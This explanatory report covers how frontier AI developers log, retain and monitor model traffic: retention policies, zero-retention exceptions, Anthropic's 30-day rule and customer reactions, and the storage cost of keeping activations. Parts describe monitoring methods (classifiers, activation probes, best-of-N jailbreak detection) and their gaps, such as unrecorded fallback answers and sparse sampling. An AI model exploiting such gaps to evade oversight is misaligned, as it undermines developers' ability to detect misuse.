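# How much telemetry frontier AI developers can log, transmit and retain for safety monitoring

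## What do AI developers record, and what are the records for?

Telemetry is everything an AI developer records about the use of its models. It includes the text people send and receive, data about each request, the scores safety software assigns, and occasionally the intermediate numbers the model computes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, need part of it for billing and repairs. They also search it for misuse, such as a customer using a model to break into computer networks, and for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating other software) that exceed their instructions.

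Businesses that send confidential material to these models often prefer that no record be kept. That preference conflicted with safety monitoring in June 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of storage a condition of using its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the rule even to customers whose arrangements had previously ruled out storage. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a way to monitor records that the customer holds or encrypts.

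### The path of one request

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model. When an employee types a question, the bank's software adds its own instructions and perhaps a few documents, then sends all of this, called the prompt, to a server. The server may belong to Anthropic or to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service runs models from several developers.

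The first kind of record is metadata, which is data about a request other than its content, such as the account, time, network address, length and model. Cloud providers routinely log much of this. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes logs, kept in the customer's own cloud project, that record who "did what, where, and when". Metadata gives limited information, but investigators can use it. For example, Anthropic compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical usage, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

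The model then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Storing all the activations would take far more room than storing the text, and the hardware normally overwrites them within moments. A server can keep the key/value tensors, which the model calculates from its activations, for longer. This saves time when many requests begin with the same long text, because the server can reuse its earlier work. OpenAI may hold these tensors in encrypted form on the machine's own storage for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory until the cache expires, according to its *API and data retention*.

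Safety software can use activations before they are discarded. A classifier is a model that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse, and an activation probe is a small classifier that scores activations instead of text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe screens traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a full language model. Anthropic's probes use every layer and cover both the prompt and the answer, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and cover only the prompt. With either design, the developer can store the score without storing the activations.

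Before it answers, the model may write out its reasoning and produce tool calls, which are instructions for other software to do something such as search a database or run a program. If the tool belongs to the bank, the bank's software runs it and returns the result in a new request, so a single task can generate dozens of requests. The transcript is the stored text of the prompts, outputs, tool calls and any reasoning the developer records. Tools can also leave copies of data with third parties, and OpenAI warns that data which reaches a third party's tool server falls under that party's retention policy.

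A request to OpenAI can leave two kinds of stored data: abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs may contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". Application state is the data a feature needs to store to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. Approved customers can use an option called Modified Abuse Monitoring, under which OpenAI leaves customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, except in rare cases involving images and files. Features that store application state still work under this option.

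Finally, developers record counts, such as the number of tokens billed or the share of traffic on a given topic. Anthropic produces its topic figures with a tool that groups conversations into broad clusters.

### Logging, transmitting and retaining

People tend to confuse three acts when they argue about this data. Logging means writing a record, transmitting means moving it to another system or company, and retaining means keeping it. The bank's prompt shows how one can happen without another.

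If the bank wants to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, through Bedrock, it must set its account to the `aws_review` mode. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS then logs prompts and answers and keeps them for up to 30 days, but does not transmit them to Anthropic. The bank could instead send the same prompt directly to Anthropic, to a less capable model, under a zero data retention arrangement. The prompt then reaches Anthropic's servers, where classifiers can examine it, but Anthropic may not retain it after sending the answer.

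A company can also write a record that it is not allowed to keep. When a customer runs a long OpenAI request in the background, OpenAI holds the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. OpenAI then deletes the response if the customer is under Modified Abuse Monitoring and has not asked for storage.

These settings are policy and can change quickly. In June 2026, AWS offered Fable 5 only to customers who instructed it to retain their data and share it with the model's provider, according to an earlier version of its *Data retention*. AWS now calls that mode "legacy" and says it shares no content with providers.

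AWS treats human review of content as a separate permission from retention. It publishes a ready-made policy for organisations that accept retention for abuse detection but cannot let people review their content. An organisation that adopts the policy loses access to Fable 5, because Anthropic requires Bedrock customers to allow human review when they use that model.

### When the checks run

Live monitoring uses checks that finish before or while the answer reaches the user, so they can block it. Anthropic runs several versions of Claude at once as classifiers. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's response, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the response entirely. A check on a single exchange needs only that exchange, so the developer can delete the text as soon as the check is done.

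Later review means checking stored records after the model's answer has been sent. Some of it happens within hours or days and looks for patterns that no single request reveals. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's restrictions. To detect this, the developer needs recent transcripts and enough metadata to link them. Anthropic uses a technique called hierarchical summarization to monitor computer use and possible cyber misuse. Software summarizes each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for account-level signs of trouble.

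A search of old records usually begins with information that arrives late, such as a victim's report or a post on a hacker forum. Anthropic's investigators compare such information with the company's internal systems. The search depends on which records were stored and on the retention window, which is the time between a record's creation and its deletion. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but keeps all traffic for Fable 5. Flagged traffic alone is enough to check whether a flag was right, but it is of little use for finding what the classifier missed.

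OpenAI's monitoring has much the same components. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as the company's tools after a model's launch. OpenAI may learn of incidents through automated monitoring or from employees, users, regulators or the press. A journalist's tip is much less useful if the relevant transcripts are no longer available.

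On 29 March 2026, Anthropic completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards, ten weeks before the 30-day requirement took effect. The company also monitors its own staff's use of AI. One of its risk reports lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, inside the company. None of this shows how well the methods work, and *Building safeguards for Claude* gives no figures for how much misuse each one catches.

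### Who holds the records

Some records stay with the user or business customer. When Claude operates a computer, the customer's environment captures and stores the screenshots and files, though anything included in a prompt still reaches the model. Anthropic can also export technical traces of requests to a monitoring service the customer chooses, and that service's rules apply to the traces after delivery.

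For the rest, who holds the data depends on the route. In privacy law, a "data processor" is a company that handles data on another's behalf, and Anthropic assigns that role as follows:

| Route to Claude | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API (its interface for other companies' software) | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic |
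| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google Cloud |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |

Two of these routes run through AWS, but a different company is in charge of the data in each, which a customer could easily overlook. The published terms for Google's platform conflict. Anthropic states that retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, but Google Cloud says Fable 5 users must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic. Google's sentence may be left over from June, when AWS had a similar rule, or "sharing" may mean that Anthropic's software analyses records that stay on Google's machines. The bank's lawyers would have to ask which explanation is correct.

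In the newest arrangements, the customer holds the monitoring records while the developer runs the detection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one such system, in which the records can be stored in the customer's cloud account.

### What zero data retention promises

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, with stated exceptions that vary by developer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) names one exception, for images that OpenAI's systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic makes a broader exception for any chat or session that its automated systems flag, and may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever the customer's arrangement.

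The gap is narrower than it looks because OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR). After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

Software can still examine text under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic offers some customers temporary ZDR on its Covered Models, which are models whose capabilities trigger extra safeguards, including 30-day retention by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, live classifiers still run on all of that traffic. OpenAI's existing ZDR-compatible systems also evaluate each interaction, one at a time.

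Zero data retention (ZDR) does not clearly cover metadata either. OpenAI's terms exclude "customer content" from the abuse logs but list classifier outputs as a separate item, so OpenAI seems free to keep the classifier scores. Anthropic exempts Claude Code usage statistics from ZDR if the customer has turned on metrics logging.

A company's ZDR arrangement with Anthropic also does not cover documents it uploads to Anthropic's file storage or batches of jobs it submits for later processing, and Anthropic does not block these requests. Individuals mostly cannot get ZDR. It never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

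### Safety use and training use

A company that stores a customer's text could in principle train its next model on it, which worries customers. The terms for business customers address storage and training separately. OpenAI says that since 1 March 2023 it has not trained on data from its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same commitment for the data it retains, and denies that it introduced the 30-day rule in order to train on that data. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also states its restriction on training separately from its retention rules.

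The two promises protect customers differently, though. A promise not to train governs what a company does with the records it keeps, and customers must largely trust the company to comply. If a company honours a promise not to retain, it has no record to train on. Some customers need a promise not to retain even if they trust the company not to train, because they work under rules about who may see certain material. Anthropic's customers gave privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports as examples.

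### Limits on the record

Several constraints keep developers from recording everything. Storage and bandwidth cost money, and Anthropic's classifiers already have to process trillions of tokens. Live checks can delay the model's answer. The law requires companies to delete some records and preserve others. Thieves might steal stored data, courts might demand it, and employees might read it. Customers can also refuse consent. If the bank's settings forbid retention and the bank calls a model that requires it, AWS blocks the request. A developer that requires too much retention may therefore lose the traffic it wanted to monitor.

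## How long do developers keep records today?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all set a retention period of about 30 days for transcripts they keep for safety purposes. The period is a maximum at OpenAI and Amazon but a minimum for Anthropic's Covered Models. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve the right to keep some records longer, so in practice the safety team has about a month to find a reason to keep a transcript before the company deletes it.

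Microsoft's rule is less clear. In September 2024, the privacy page for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, gave a 30-day retention limit, but Microsoft later removed that sentence. Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether the limit still applied, in a post titled *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. A Microsoft employee replied that it did, and that Microsoft stored nothing for customers approved for modified abuse monitoring. The reply is from February 2025, so the Azure row below may be out of date. The other rows give the rules in force in autumn 2026.

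| Service | Default window | What the company keeps longer | Who may read it | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Records it needs to obey the law or prevent harm | OpenAI's reviewers | With OpenAI's approval |
| Azure OpenAI | Up to 30 days | No exception mentioned | Microsoft holds the data; OpenAI has no access | With Microsoft's approval |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Flagged content, up to two years; records the law requires | A small group of approved reviewers | Temporarily, for eligible customers |
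| Anthropic, other models for businesses | Set by the customer's agreement | Flagged content, up to two years | Approved reviewers | For eligible customers |
| Claude Fable models on AWS Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | Suspected child sexual abuse material, for review | AWS, if a classifier flags it | Temporarily, for eligible customers |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Suspected child sexual abuse material, for review | Software only, with the same exception | For eligible customers, on request |
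| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Suspected child sexual abuse material, for review | Nobody, with the same exception | Standard |

Individual subscribers have separate terms. Anthropic already kept prompts and outputs from its Free, Pro and Max plans before it changed the rules for businesses.

### OpenAI's 30-day logs

OpenAI writes abuse-monitoring logs for almost everything customers do through its API. It lists no retention for a few services, including audio transcription and its moderation tool. It can keep logs past 30 days if the law requires it, or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". It gives no maximum for either case.

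Customers who want OpenAI to keep less data must apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). Both remove customer content from the abuse logs and make the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. They differ in how they treat application state.

A setting called `store` controls whether OpenAI saves a response for later use. In the Responses API, one of its main interfaces, OpenAI saves responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns `store` off. ZDR forces it off. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the choice to the customer, so if a bank is approved for it but leaves `store` on, OpenAI still keeps the bank's responses for at least 30 days. These responses are stored outside the abuse logs, but they could probably still be stolen or obtained through a court order.

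Some application state lasts much longer. OpenAI keeps saved conversations until the customer deletes them. It keeps objects from its older Assistants API for 30 days after someone deletes them, and indefinitely if no one does. The API transcripts that OpenAI keeps longest may therefore be ones that customers forgot to delete.

A customer's choice of storage region also affects how much OpenAI logs. To store data in any region outside the United States, a customer must first get approval for abuse-monitoring controls. Many businesses that choose European storage will therefore have ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, and OpenAI will have little of their text to search. The regional storage commitment covers only customer content, so OpenAI may store account data, usage statistics and other metadata elsewhere.

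### What can lengthen a window

A flag from an automated system is probably the most important exception for business customers. If Anthropic's software flags a chat on its 29th day, the company may keep it for up to two years instead of deleting it the next day. A false alarm could also extend retention, at least until someone checks it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article, complains that neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack. Customers therefore have no good way to estimate how much of their text could be kept for the longer period.

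The 30-day default for OpenAI's abuse logs also covers the classifier scores in them.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because the company had never kept their data.

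Under its exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them and keeps possible matches for manual review. AWS may block the request, store the material and have someone review it, but only to decide whether it is abuse material. AWS may then report the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, or to another authority.

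### The 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs on every platform offering either one. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic extended the rule to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

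Anthropic justified the rule by citing best-of-N jailbreaking and other misuse spread over many requests, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It is less clear from this why Anthropic needed records from banks and law firms that had negotiated ZDR, since they seem unlikely to misuse the models this way. Anthropic gave a better reason in September, when it said that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A thief using those credentials looks like the customer until someone notices unusual activity on the account.

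The rule changed nothing for customers with standard retention. It affected organisations that used Claude with ZDR, directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned these organisations that their negotiated ZDR agreements would not cover traffic to the new models, and that they could not opt out. They could keep ZDR only by staying on older models.

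A customer could limit retention by separating its work with Covered Models from its other work. Anthropic does not allow ZDR in any workspace (a division of a customer's account) that can access a Covered Model, but the customer's other workspaces keep it. On Microsoft's cloud, a ZDR customer has to create a separate Azure subscription for these models. AWS applies the rule model by model, so it does not retain prompts to Opus 4.8 even if the account allows retention for Fable 5.

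At launch, this left a gap in the records on Bedrock. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5 about a topic such as hacking, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In June, AWS handled that answer under Opus 4.8's rules, so it neither retained the answer nor shared it with Anthropic. The original request presumably stayed in the Fable 5 record. An investigator could then have seen a suspicious user's request but not the answer.

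### Who at Anthropic may read the transcripts

Anthropic loosened its written promises about human access within seven weeks. On launch day, the Hacker News user lebovic shared the policy's original wording in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. In that version, Anthropic said its employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers would read the text, using tools that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading it.

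By 26 July, Anthropic had rewritten the passage. It now says human review can happen only through "a controlled access path", and gives a flag for potential harm as an example. Anthropic removed the word "serious" and the promise about copying and downloading. It still limits access to approved reviewers and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

The exception to deletion changed as well. In June, Anthropic said it would keep a transcript beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. In July, Anthropic replaced the investigation condition with a flag from an automated system, which seems much easier to meet. Its *Covered Models* page still refers to an investigation. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, since companies often reword help pages to match what they already do, but customers whose lawyers approved the June text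 may want to review the current version.

### Leaving the cloud provider's boundary

Before June, a bank using Claude through Bedrock could tell its regulator that its prompts never left AWS and Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) says this guarantee got Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews. For Fable 5, AWS told customers that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

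This created legal work even for customers who trusted Anthropic. Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that handles data for another company that already handles it for the customer. The bank would have to amend its data-processing agreement, add Anthropic to its list of sub-processors and reconsider its legal basis for each use of the model. American health-privacy law also requires hospitals to have a contract called a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient data, and some hospitals had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. InfoQ reported that the agreement they needed might not exist yet.

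It was also unclear where the data went. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, noted that AWS described the data as leaving its boundary, while Anthropic said that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. He suggested that both could be right if the files were stored in AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing.

Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when they store it abroad. I think this objection is weaker than his others, because AWS is also an American company, so the authorities could already demand the data from it, and sharing the data would have let them demand it from a second company too.

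Farris's criticism of the rollout is more convincing. AWS switched on the data-sharing setting when it released the models, without warning security teams. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, and AWS recorded that command in a different log from the one many monitoring tools watched. AWS's launch post included code for enabling sharing, but according to Farris, AWS had not yet published its instructions for blocking it.

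By the time Fable 5.1 was released, AWS had replaced data sharing with its own review. That removes most of the sub-processor problem, but Anthropic now relies on AWS to search these records. Either company may also find it harder to spot an attacker who splits a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API.

Data kept within AWS may still be stored in more than one country. If a customer lets AWS send requests to whichever region has spare capacity, AWS stores each transcript in the region that processed the request. A German bank that needs its records to stay in Germany would have to check that setting.

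### How customers reacted

Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while selling it to customers. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* reported on 10 June, citing unnamed sources, that Fable 5 was missing from the model menu in Microsoft's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Other Claude models remained available because they ran under ZDR. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed a Reuters report that Microsoft's legal teams were evaluating the new requirements. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* described the restriction as temporary and said Microsoft feared staff might accidentally share confidential information.

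Reuters and Windows Report both credited The Verge, so their stories add little independent confirmation. The detail about the missing menu entry makes The Verge's report fairly credible. But the report shows only that Microsoft paused to review the terms, which any large company might do when a supplier changes its data rules overnight.

Other objections came from organisations with less room to compromise. One German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the requirement a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the questions. The tests would lose their value if the questions leaked, a concern unrelated to privacy law.

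Some customers supported the rule. Anthropic's launch-day page quoted the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic for its transparency about data handling and retention. Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish, so they are weak evidence of what customers in general thought. By September, Stripe was also endorsing Anthropic's plan to let Stripe hold the conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

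The amount of business Anthropic lost because of the rule is hard to measure. Customers had only three days with the models before Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access on 12 June, citing a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with the retention rule still in place. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that "many businesses" declined to use the model, but gives no number.

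### What Anthropic changed

In an August risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic said its data retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not follow, and in the same month it promised approved business customers that they could use its most capable models with zero data retention.

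On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let customers hold the monitoring records themselves. It offered eligible customers ZDR until the system is ready. Anthropic said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers. It reported that most of them understood the safety argument, but that many in regulated industries could not easily let another company hold their data, because they would have to notify their own customers and update their contracts. Anthropic has also published guidance on which Covered Model configurations health-care customers can use under a business associate agreement with the company.

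CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change. Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default and applied it again when it designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. It can also withdraw a customer's temporary exemption, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, the exemption runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS plans to keep all of the exempted customers' Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days.

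## How much data would it take to keep everything?

A developer can afford to keep the text of every request, but storing every activation would cost more than the largest AI companies earn. Suppose an employee at the bank asks Claude about a contract, and the question, contract and answer total 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text. Anthropic does not publish the dimensions of its models, but if Claude had the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly in 2024, the activations for this one exchange would take up 41 gigabytes.

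### Bytes per token

English text takes about four bytes per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for a sample of English, and an English character normally takes one byte. Ordinary file compression would reduce this. Images can take much more storage per token. If a model reads a one-megabyte screenshot as 1,500 tokens, the screenshot takes nearly 700 bytes per token.

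The size of the activations depends on the number of layers, the width of the model (how many numbers each layer passes on for each token) and the bytes used for each number. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At two bytes per number, the sum for one token is:

126 layers × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.1 megabytes

A single layer takes 32,768 bytes, or about 33 kilobytes, which is roughly 8,000 times as much as the text.

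This figure counts only the result that each layer passes to the next. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B also computes a longer intermediate list of 53,248 numbers, and keeping those lists would add 13.4 megabytes per token.

The attention cache, where the server keeps its key/value tensors, is smaller. For each token, every layer of the model stores a key and a value for each of eight "heads", which are parts of the layer that look back at earlier text. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The total is therefore:

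126 layers × 2 × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 megabytes

Meta kept this figure low by having 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be 16 times larger and would take up more space than the activations. A safety team would have to train new probes for the cache, because its existing ones were trained on activations rather than on keys and values.

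A probe score takes two to four bytes. If the developer keeps one score per conversation instead of one per token, the storage is negligible.

The totals differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its activations take up 1.3 megabytes per token. That is about a third of the storage needed for Llama 3.1 405B, although the 70B model has only about a sixth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). The figures for Llama 3.1 405B are therefore only a rough guide to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

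### A trillion tokens a day

The table below multiplies these sizes by a trillion tokens a day. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB), and an exabyte (EB) is 1,000 petabytes. The cost column shows the monthly bill once 30 days of records have built up, assuming $20 per terabyte per month, which is close to what large cloud providers have long charged for standard storage in bulk.

| Record | Per token | Per day | 30 days | Sustained bandwidth | Monthly cost |
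|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 bytes | 4 TB | 120 TB | 0.4 gigabits per second | $2,400 |
| One probe score per token | 4 bytes | 4 TB | 120 TB | 0.4 gigabits per second | $2,400 |
| Activations, one layer | 33 KB | 33 PB | 1 EB | 3 terabits per second | $20 million |
| Attention cache | 0.5 MB | 0.5 EB | 15 EB | 48 terabits per second | $310 million |
| Activations, all layers | 4.1 MB | 4.1 EB | 124 EB | 380 terabits per second | $2.5 billion |

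Inside a data centre, bandwidth is a smaller problem than storage, at least for one layer. If each server processes 5,000 tokens a second, a developer would need about 2,300 servers to process a trillion tokens a day. Each server would send out 1.3 gigabits of one-layer activations per second, which a modern data-centre network can carry. For all layers, each would have to send 165 gigabits per second, which could interfere with serving customers.

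The cost column leaves out backup copies, indexes and the labour of running the system. Developers that own their storage would pay less than the list price. Cloud providers also sell much cheaper archive storage, but retrieving the data can take hours, and they usually bill for several months even if the customer deletes the data after 30 days. Even with a 90% discount, storing all layers would cost $250 million a month.

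### The traffic developers report

A trillion tokens a day is far below what the largest developers now process. On 28 October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's APIs for its own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the rate a year earlier (Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. The rate had risen 40% in three months, as *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also reported.

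Google's consumer products add much more. In May, *I/O 2026* (2026) put the total across all Google products at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day. The APIs were then processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, which is about a quarter of the total.

In a post that The Stack dates to 31 March 2026, OpenAI said its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is about 22 trillion tokens a day, excluding ChatGPT.

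The next table shows how much storage 30 days of this traffic would require if every token passed through a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A zettabyte (ZB) is 1,000 exabytes. The amounts in brackets are monthly costs at the same $20 per terabyte.

| Traffic | Tokens per day | Text | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 2.6 PB ($52,000) | 21 EB ($425 million) | 2.7 ZB ($54 billion) |
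| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 5.5 PB ($110,000) | 45 EB ($910 million) | 5.7 ZB ($114 billion) |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 13 PB ($260,000) | 105 EB ($2.1 billion) | 13 ZB ($264 billion) |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $127.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Storing every layer for the API traffic alone would cost $342 billion a quarter, more than two and a half times that revenue. Storing one layer would cost $2.7 billion a quarter, about 2% of revenue, which Alphabet could afford but would need a very good reason to spend.

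Developers delete transcripts after 30 days mainly for legal, privacy and commercial reasons, rather than to save on storage. If Google kept a full year of API text at October's rate, it would have 67 petabytes, which would cost about $1.3 million a month to store.

These token counts probably exaggerate the amount of distinct text. The Decoder argued that an earlier Google total, 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of actual use. Agents are one source of repetition, because their software often resends the whole history of a task with each new step. If a task takes 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain 1,275,000 tokens, but only 50,000 are new. A developer that stored each passage once would need about a twenty-fifth of the space. The saving on stored activations would be similar if its servers reused earlier computations.

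The same caution applies to the cost of activations, since many of Google's tokens probably pass through models much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If both effects together cut the total by a factor of 100, storing the activations from every layer for Google's API traffic would still cost over $1 billion a month.

But API traffic is growing. Google's *Q4 earnings call* remarks put it at just over 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier, and it has since tripled. Unless storage gets cheaper at a similar pace, any plan to keep activations will cost more each year.

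### What researchers have stored

Researchers store activations in bulk, though for far fewer tokens. The largest documented case in this report is Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project that trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk.

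Most of the autoencoders were trained on activations from 8 billion tokens. Storing these activations for one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) at four bytes per number. The team recorded three locations in each layer, which took about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes) in total for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. A service running a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B and processing a trillion tokens a day would fill the project's entire 22.5 petabytes in about 16 hours if it kept activations from one layer, and in about eight minutes if it kept them from every layer.

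Reading the data back was also hard. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for the disks required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team built shared servers that let several training jobs use the same stream. A safety team running a new probe over stored activations would have the same problem on a larger scale. If a service handled a trillion tokens a day, reading one day of one-layer records at one gibibyte per second would take almost a year. Reading from a thousand disks or servers at once could cut that to less than nine hours.

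Anthropic described a related difficulty in a post for engineers. Its researchers have to shuffle activations before training an autoencoder, or the autoencoder may learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. Shuffling was easy when the data fitted on a single graphics processor, but once the data outgrew the available memory, Anthropic had to spread the shuffle across many machines.

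Developers can also collect activations from very large models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, modified the server software for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and collected 3 billion activations overnight. If each activation was one layer's output at the model's published width of 7,168 numbers, they would take up about 43 terabytes at two bytes per number. By comparison, Google's APIs process 3 billion tokens in less than six seconds.

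All of these projects collected activations for research, from text the researchers chose. They show that collecting activations is feasible for billions of tokens, but a developer monitoring customers would have to do so for trillions every day without slowing the service.

### Keeping less

The simplest way to store less data is to sample requests. If a developer kept one layer of activations for one request in a thousand, a trillion tokens a day would produce 33 terabytes a day, and storing 30 days of data would cost about $20,000 a month. That may be enough to study ordinary use or train new probes. It is a poor way to investigate a particular incident, because the chance that the developer kept the activations for any given request is only 0.1%. If an attacker sent 500 variations of a forbidden prompt, there would be about a 39% chance that the sample included at least one of them, and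 even then it would probably include only one.

A developer can improve on random sampling by keeping activations only when a classifier flags a conversation. If the classifier flags 0.1% of traffic, the developer stores about as much data as it would with a 0.1% random sample, but far more of it is relevant. But it will have no activations for any misuse the classifier misses.

Storing activations from only one layer cuts storage by a factor of 126 for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer could later rerun single-layer probes like Google DeepMind's on the stored data, but not all-layer probes like Anthropic's. The developer also has to choose the layer before it knows what future probes will need.

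Averaging saves more storage. If a developer averages one layer's activations over a 2,000-token conversation, it stores one list of 16,384 numbers, or about 16 bytes per token. But a harmful passage of only 20 tokens contributes 1% of the average, so a probe may well miss it.

Lower precision gives a modest saving. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the total, and using half a byte cuts it to a quarter. The main difficulty is that some activations are far larger than the rest, so a scale wide enough for them rounds the ordinary ones too coarsely. Projects that compress activations often drop the extreme ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the makers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, filtered out unusually large activations but did not specify the exact threshold. The paper therefore tried cut-offs of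 5, 10 and 20 times the median. A safety team would want to know what its compression method discards before relying on the result.

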